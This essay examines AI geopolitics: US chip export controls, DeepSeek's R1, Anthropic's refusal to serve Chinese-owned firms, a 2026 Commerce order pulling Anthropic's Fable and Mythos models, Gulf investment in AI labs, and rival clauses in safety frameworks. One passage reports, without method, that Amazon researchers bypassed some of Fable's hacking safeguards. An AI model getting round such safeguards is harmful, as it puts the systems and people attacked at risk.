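Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes how BIS expanded its "foreign direct product" rules, which let it control some goods made abroad with American technology.

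BIS defined the banned chips by their performance, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for China. It sold the H800 there until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and then the H20, which is less efficient for training models but good at running them.

Since then the government has both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled some model weights. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell China some stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence. According to Baker McKenzie, it now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets conditions such as independent testing in the United States.

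### DeepSeek's R1 and the case for tighter controls

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but some Chinese developers were using its models through the API. In June 2024 it warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on July 9. It did not publicly give competition with China as the reason, although Altman published his article about democratic and authoritarian AI sixteen days after the block began. Eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

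On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's model of the same kind. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW (2025) reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $6 million. The chip controls seemed to have failed, because a Chinese company had apparently built a competitive model for so little money.

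Nine days later, Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models of a year earlier, which he estimated would halve the expected cost again. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as those models, and he thought DeepSeek had done no better. The $6 million also covered only one training run, and DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion.

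He then argued that cheaper training made the controls more important, because companies usually spend the savings on training a better model. American and Chinese developers would both adopt DeepSeek's methods, and the side with more chips would still be ahead. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China got those chips, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead, but if it didn't, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

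Amodei accepted that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but argued that they could not hide $100 billion worth. He also wanted the US to ban exports of the H20 chip. But he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and he wrote that everyone, including people in China, should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. He wanted to deny China military dominance. Using a chip ban to do that makes it hard to share the other benefits, because hospitals and armies can use the same chips.

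#### Nvidia's objection

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He argued that the United States would gain more if China's many AI researchers kept building with American technology. Nvidia had a financial interest in this argument, but Anthropic also had a financial interest in its own argument, because it competed with Chinese laboratories and sold no chips.

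People without Nvidia's financial interest in chip sales shared some of its doubts. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. It also warns that overly broad controls can cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership.

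The effect of the controls depends largely on how soon China can make enough good chips of its own. Amodei thought this was some way off, because Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and China might not be able to make enough of them. If he was right, the controls could hold China back during the years he considered decisive. If Huawei caught up sooner, the United States would have gained only a fairly short delay and given a rival chipmaker a protected market. DeepSeek's success doesn't settle whether the controls can work, because it had bought many of its chips before BIS banned them, or had bought chip models that were still legal.

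#### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in March 2025

The White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan gave both companies a chance to propose policies in response to R1. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled and compared it to Huawei, a much harsher description than Amodei's. It suggested that America's closest allies ban Chinese models that put users' privacy or security at risk. It also argued that American developers needed the right to train on copyrighted material, because Chinese developers would use it anyway.

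Anthropic asked for export controls on the H20 chip and for a lower limit on the number of chips that companies in many other countries could buy without a licence. It also wanted the government to test powerful models for national-security risks, and called for a large expansion of the electricity supply for AI.

Both companies asked for more infrastructure at home and for government action to make things harder for Chinese competitors. But OpenAI's copyright request shows how the race with China can be used to argue for almost anything. OpenAI would have benefited from the right to train on books and newspapers even if no Chinese laboratory existed, because authors and publishers were already suing it. Anthropic at least asked for government testing, which could slow its own releases.

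### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic had long barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it closed this route with a new rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The company would no longer serve organisations controlled by owners in countries where it didn't offer its products, wherever those organisations operated. This included any firm more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those countries.

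Suppose a technology company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. The Singapore firm could previously have used Claude because it was in a supported country. Under Anthropic's new rule it can't, even if all its staff and customers are Singaporean. If the Beijing company owned 40 percent, the firm would pass the numerical test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Beijing company controlled it by other means, such as special voting rights.

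The rule is less clear about longer chains of ownership. If the Beijing company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the Singapore firm, its economic share of the firm is only 36 percent, but it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic did not explain how it would count such a chain, though the rule's broader language about control suggests it would refuse the firm.

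OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule might affect. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at about $5 billion, so it may have given up a few percent of its sales. Semafor called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was already unavailable there. Anthropic's rule was new because it refused customers based on their ownership rather than their location.

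Anthropic's main reason for refusing majority-Chinese-owned customers was that authoritarian governments can legally force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. Its other reasons were that Chinese-owned subsidiaries could use Claude to build products for the military, or train competing models on its answers through distillation. The last reason is partly commercial, because distillation would help Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic could have fought distillation by watching for customers who sent suspicious numbers of requests, but it chose to refuse all majority-Chinese-owned customers, including those who only wanted help with ordinary office work.

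Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned firms is one of the clearest cases in which national-security framing made a company's commitment stricter and cost it money. It also shows how much the framing had changed since Dragonfly, when Google's employees objected to a particular product that would help a government censor and monitor people. Anthropic would not sell Chinese-owned firms even a harmless service, because the Chinese state might one day make use of them.

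The rule can stop a large company that signs contracts in its own name, has public ownership records, and employs lawyers who would worry about breaking the terms. It is much less effective against someone who creates accounts under false names or buys access from a reseller. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has frequently warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. The rule also could not keep Chinese companies from all strong American AI, since OpenAI had published gpt-oss for anyone to download a month earlier.

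### The export order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both used the same underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards blocked most hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards so that its users could defend their own systems.

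Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for not complying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

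Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order seems to have followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a fuller account of the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that officials had imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

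Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. After two weeks of testing, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If that is right, keeping Fable from Chinese spies because of this bypass would have done little good, since they already had a domestic model that could find those flaws. Officials might still have worried that the bypass pointed to weaknesses nobody had yet found, but Lutnick didn't explain in the letter which military uses he had in mind.

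#### Is using a model an export?

The order also raised a legal problem for every company that sells AI online. Export law clearly covers sending a controlled item abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But people who use Fable send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, without ever receiving Fable's weights.

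Harvard Law Review argues that giving Chinese customers access to an AI model is probably not an export, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has held that potential access alone doesn't count as receiving a technology. The government could reply that customers can gradually acquire the technology through distillation, and Anthropic's own warnings would be useful evidence. But the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished software, even though it can also help a skilled engineer reconstruct its source code.

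Rozenshtein also considers whether dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That reading could justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weaker basis for barring all foreigners from asking about anything.

Commerce also used an unusual procedure, an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence without first making a public rule. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Members of Congress asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that Commerce's letter hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global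 (2026).

#### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of this continued work already under way, but after the order, Anthropic was making these promises to a department that had just shown it could shut down the company's best products.

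Anthropic had fought the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in court, but it complied with this order and negotiated. Commerce wanted stricter safeguards, which Anthropic could provide without permitting the uses it had refused the Pentagon on principle. It was also losing far more each day than in the Pentagon dispute, because Fable was a product for the general public.

#### Had Anthropic asked for this?

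Some people blamed Anthropic itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that by describing its product as a weapon, the company "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Lutnick's fear that foreign military intelligence would use Claude also closely resembled the reason Anthropic had given nine months earlier for banning Chinese-owned companies.

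Still, Anthropic had not argued for an order like this one. The chip controls it supported apply to countable goods and particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order cut off British scientists and Canadian employees along with Chinese spies. In an essay published earlier in June, Amodei had argued for letting the government block dangerous models, but only on the basis of outside assessment and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A company can consistently want a regulator and object when an official acts without the procedures a regulator would have to follow.

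The episode exposes a risk in Anthropic's argument. A company that tells the government its technology could decide a contest between states has little control over how officials use that argument. Anthropic wanted officials to restrict chips and pass careful laws, but they could use the same premise to decide who was allowed to use Claude, and an existing export law let them move much faster than Congress.

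It is hard to tell whether officials were also punishing Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Reuters' source close to the company said officials had tested Fable and approved its release beforehand. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

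President Trump had signed an order on June 2 setting up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

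A Chinese company can rent chips in another country without smuggling anything. Amodei's argument that nobody could smuggle a million chips into China did not cover this. BIS addressed such rentals on November 19 with a rule on data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

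The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. That equals the performance of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across linked data centres. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

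Like Anthropic's ban, the rule applies to customers based on their parent company, not just their address. This test predates Anthropic's ban. In guidance that May, BIS (2026) explained that its licence requirement for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule also avoids the legal problem in the June order because it controls where the physical chips go, so it doesn't need to treat each use of them as an export.

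Officials disagreed about how hard to press China. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The week before, the Treasury secretary had accused Commerce of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with Beijing. Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once run Megaspeed.

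In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. BIS therefore has a detailed public rule for renting chips to Chinese companies but no comparable one for giving foreigners access to a model. It stopped the release of Fable with a letter and may have to send another to stop a future release.

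## The Gulf states: investment and data centres

Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, partly because authoritarian governments can force companies to cooperate with them. That month it also announced an investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI was already planning a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Hereditary rulers govern both countries, and neither country allows political parties. Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the public that democracies must lead in AI, so they needed to explain these deals.

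### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

OpenAI took Emirati money before it agreed to build anything in the UAE. MGX, a technology fund that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round that October. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils global initiative to support democratic AI development*, MGX was also a partner in Stargate, the plan OpenAI announced in January 2025 to build $500 billion worth of American data centres over four years. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also controls G42, the country's main AI company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story.

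On May 7, 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and start a fund for local companies. In return, the governments would invest in Stargate. OpenAI hoped to begin with ten projects. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its enormous investments to pay off, and was also presenting the programme as a way to counter China.

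OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", by which it meant, for example, letting people decide for themselves how to use AI, stopping governments from using it "to amass control", and keeping markets free. The programme did not require partner governments to hold elections. In a note on security, OpenAI described its goal as a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and in June OpenAI (2025) contrasted democratic AI with China's "autocratic version". In practice, "democratic" mostly described the country that supplied the technology, so a monarchy could qualify by buying American technology.

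### The terms of Stargate UAE

The UAE became the programme's first partner two weeks after the launch. During President Trump's visit that month, the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity. OpenAI's part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster, which would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the finished cluster will have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips by early 2028. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, so Stargate UAE would be close to the scale that worried him.

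G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the website of the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco provides security and networking, and SoftBank is also a partner. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 pays for the construction, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips too. If so, American companies will run machines owned by a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls.

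According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The two governments also promised stricter checks on customers' identities. These rules mainly determine who can sell the computing power, so an Emirati ministry could still buy it from Oracle or OpenAI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models.

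The terms in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* match some of the programme's principles much better than others.

| OpenAI's principles for the programme | What it announced for the UAE |
|---|---|
| Preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" | Help for government and other sectors in using OpenAI's tools, with no stated limit on Emirati agencies |
| People choose how they work with and direct AI | Access to ChatGPT nationwide |
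| A free market with free competition | G42, which the national security adviser controls, is the local partner |
| Partners invest in Stargate | The UAE invests in Stargate's American data centres |
| Close partnership with the US government | OpenAI developed the agreement in "close coordination" with Washington |

The promise about government control, which would matter most to people living in the UAE, has nothing comparable to the money or official involvement behind the promises that benefit the United States. OpenAI's ordinary usage policy restricts some kinds of surveillance, including spyware and biometric identification such as facial recognition, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it would enforce those rules against an Emirati security agency.

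OpenAI also promised each partner a version of ChatGPT "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". The phrase echoes Lincoln's description of democratic government, but in a monarchy the rulers have most of the say over what the country needs. An Emirati version might be better at the local dialect, or it might avoid questions about the ruling families. OpenAI added principles for local versions in February 2026, nine months after it signed up the UAE.

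OpenAI was more specific about security. It promised that nobody would gain access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it would assess the risks before deploying each new model. It also warned that some advanced models might be too dangerous for "certain deployment environments", so it could decide not to run its best models in Abu Dhabi. These measures protect OpenAI and the United States from theft, but they do little to protect Emiratis from their own government, which is a legitimate customer.

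### Construction and the Iran war

In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026, slightly later than planned, that the first two buildings were complete, with 200 megawatts of capacity. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts for 2026, which doesn't match the other accounts. The embassy also reports that the first advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May, but finished buildings and delivered chips don't measure how much computing OpenAI is doing there.

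The plan for the rest of the campus has probably changed. In March 2026, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. The next month Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its location near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later data centres around the country, add air defences and put some buildings underground. They are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

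### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of nearly 8 percent in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds but did not object to some other sovereign funds. The American Bazaar later cited the exclusion of Saudi buyers as a sign that Anthropic had avoided money from authoritarian governments, but the largest buyer of FTX's shares was a company tied to Mubadala, an Emirati state investor. Mubadala therefore owned part of Anthropic more than a year before Anthropic sought Gulf investment itself.

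Anthropic decided in July 2025 to seek investment from the Gulf states. Amodei explained why in a Slack message to staff, which WIRED obtained. He began by arguing that the Gulf had at least $100 billion to invest in AI, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep building leading models without some of it.

He then argued that Anthropic would put itself at a serious disadvantage if it refused both the data centres and the money. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote. The company had opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, but it had failed to persuade the government or the industry, and its rivals now seemed comfortable training their largest models there.

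Amodei chose to accept investment from the Gulf states but continue refusing to put data centres there. He considered chips and data centres part of AI's supply chain, and thought a government that controlled them could use them to gain military power or pressure democracies. He opposed selling advanced chips to China for the same reason. A purely financial investor would get a share of the profits but no such control, so he wanted narrow investments without other conditions.

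He admitted that even this would do harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that the investments would "enrich dictators". He called this "a real downside", but thought that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also worried about influence, because an investor who might join the next funding round has some power over a company that needs the money, and the largest sums might come with requests for the data centres he opposed. His solution was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without such promises and to refuse if investors asked for more.

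Finally, he expected people to call Anthropic hypocritical, and argued that a company can want a rule for everyone and still, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what its competitors do. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the plan an "ethical reversal", and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with Anthropic's claim to put safety first.

Amodei is right that a company can support a rule without being willing to follow it alone, just as a person can want higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. But his argument makes Anthropic's restraint depend partly on its competitors, and he could have used it to justify a Gulf data centre, since rivals were building those too. He opposed data centres there because he thought they were more dangerous than Gulf investment. Anthropic's promise therefore depends on his judgment of the danger, and employees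 and the public have no way to enforce it.

### Which Gulf funds invested, and with what rights

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) was the first to invest after the memo. In September 2025 Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described as the company's first use of Middle Eastern sovereign wealth. QIA also joined the next two rounds, of $30 billion and $65 billion, according to Zawya. MGX co-led the $30 billion round, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12, two weeks before Amodei told the Pentagon that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

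Neither QIA nor MGX can control Anthropic by voting. The company went public in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the voting structure. A company belonging to the founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class N shares carry none and belong mainly to strategic business partners. QIA and MGX are financial investors and probably hold Class A shares, but they would lose any vote in which the founders opposed them. They could still have private agreements with Anthropic that give them other rights, such as a right to receive information.

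An investor can have the kind of influence Amodei worried about without holding votes. QIA invested in three consecutive rounds, so Anthropic had reason to keep it happy between rounds. Going public should reduce that pressure, because the company can now raise money from many more investors.

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts the Abu Dhabi fund MGX's gain from its Anthropic stake at $20 billion, and *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) also counts the fund among the main beneficiaries. Much of that gain is presumably still on paper, but it equals two-thirds of the cost of Stargate UAE, which Reuters puts at $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both MGX and the company building the cluster. Even if Anthropic refuses to train its models in the Gulf, it can't stop MGX from spending its profits on data centres for other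 companies.

### Keeping the Gulf on the American side

Supporters of these deals think the Gulf states will buy AI from someone, and that the seller should be the United States. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. "We are not hedging," its ambassador has said. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues, in remarks that the UAE Embassy reproduces, that Gulf data centres using American technology could help the United States outcompete China across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. According to Inc. Arabia, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed that American companies would operate the centres in the UAE.

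How much the UAE gave up depends on what China could have sold it. If Amodei was right in early 2025 that China was still some way from making enough good chips, the UAE had little choice but to buy American chips, and the US government could have demanded more in return, including limits on surveillance. But China may have better chips to export in a few years, and by then the UAE will have built its systems around American ones, so the deal could be worth more to the United States later than it was in 2025.

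The case for working with the Gulf states also rests on their money. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, said he didn't know how the United States could win the AI race without partners who had "massive capital" and plenty of energy. Cisco is a partner in Stargate UAE, so McGurk has an interest in making this argument, but the sums are large.

The argument for a single company taking Gulf money is often that its rivals will get the money if it refuses. MGX's record partly undermines this, because the fund has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Anthropic therefore did not keep MGX's money from its competitors by accepting some. The investment helped Anthropic keep up with competitors who already had Gulf money, which is closer to what Amodei argued.

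### Leverage, surveillance and theft

A data centre gives its host more power than an investment gives a shareholder. A government can cut off a data centre's electricity, delay its permits or refuse visas to its engineers for as long as the centre operates, whereas a fund can't take its money back once it has bought new shares. This supports the distinction in Amodei's memo. It also means OpenAI took on a greater risk than Anthropic, although OpenAI has data centres in the United States and could move some of its work there.

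Surveillance is a more immediate concern. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a chat app popular in the UAE, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. Its founders denied this. Corporate records linked the app to G42. Language models make this kind of spying much cheaper, and such spying is the kind of control OpenAI said democratic AI should prevent.

American supervision of the cluster is mostly aimed at dangers other than Emirati repression. G42 is testing a system that tracks every job on its clusters and lets American officials check in real time that nobody is using the chips in breach of American or Emirati law. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised the system for its transparency and called it "voluntary". The system could make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent the chips secretly. But an Emirati agency that used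 ChatGPT to look for dissidents might not break either country's law.

Meanwhile, the United States has made it easier for the UAE to get advanced technology, moving it into a group of trusted partners in July 2026. The remaining checks need to be precise, because unauthorised access to even a small share of the chips could matter. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts can hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips. A Chinese customer renting one three-hundredth of that would exceed the limit in the US government's November rule on renting chips abroad.

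OpenAI would normally need to store its model weights in Abu Dhabi to run its models there, which would also put the weights at risk. The company relies on encryption, secure hardware and access controls, which may stop an ordinary thief but are less reliable against a government with power over the site. Iran has also shown that an enemy can damage a Gulf data centre.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

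Some of these disagreements are about checkable facts. American officials could publish independent audits of who has used the Emirati chips and whether G42's tracking system has caught any violations. Several years of clean audits would weaken the security case against the deal. It would also help to know whether G42 and Emirati agencies have really stopped using Chinese AI, and whether Chinese suppliers could offer them a serious alternative in 2025.

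The most useful evidence about surveillance would be a list of the Emirati agencies that use OpenAI's models, what each agency uses them for, and any requests OpenAI has refused. OpenAI is unlikely to publish this. But outsiders can check for censorship by asking ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi and in London the same questions about political prisoners or the ruling families. If the Emirati version gives evasive answers where the British one does not, OpenAI will have built a tool that helps a government control what its people learn.

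If Anthropic abandons the limit in Amodei's memo, either by training its largest models in the Gulf or by dropping its opposition to such training clusters there while it seeks Gulf money, the investors will probably have gained the influence he feared. If it turns down a large investment because the fund offering it also wants a data centre, that would be good evidence that a company can take a monarchy's money and still refuse its other requests.

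## Safety frameworks: promises to pause and what rivals do

In his memo on Gulf money, Amodei argued that a company can support a rule without being willing to follow it alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all applied similar reasoning to their frontier safety frameworks, the published plans for handling dangerous models. Each has left itself room to do less if its rivals do less. The companies explain this mostly by referring to other developers, and rarely mention other countries.

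### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

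The promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion, because OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances. Anthropic might have met the condition if Amodei was right that AI of this kind would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and if Anthropic was one of the companies about to build it. But OpenAI would have had to accept a competitor's forecast and endorse its values. The promise also didn't restrict the rival's nationality, so a careful Chinese laboratory could have qualified, though it is hard to imagine OpenAI accepting one after Altman's 2024 article on the contest with authoritarian states.

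On April 26, 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles for OpenAI. As Euronews (2026) noted, they don't mention stepping aside for another project, and Altman didn't explain what had happened to the promise to do so. He did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". A joint slowdown is probably more realistic than stepping aside for a competitor, especially for a company with so much investment to repay. But Altman didn't say what would trigger one, so it would be even harder to tell whether OpenAI had broken its word.

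### The rival clauses of 2025

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release any model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses two thresholds instead. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no real precedent. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are.

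OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that a careless release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

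Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The duty to announce a change does constrain a company, since none would want to tell the public that it was weakening its protection against bioweapons. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is much weaker, because a company could meet it with few safeguards if the rival had almost none.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models. A rival's release could make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no specific duty to disclose that the release had affected the decision.

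On February 4, 2025, the day Google dropped its weapons pledge, Google DeepMind published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would be much less effective if only one company used them. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't say what it would have to prove or announce before relaxing its protections.

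### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outrun its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has measures to keep the risk acceptable.

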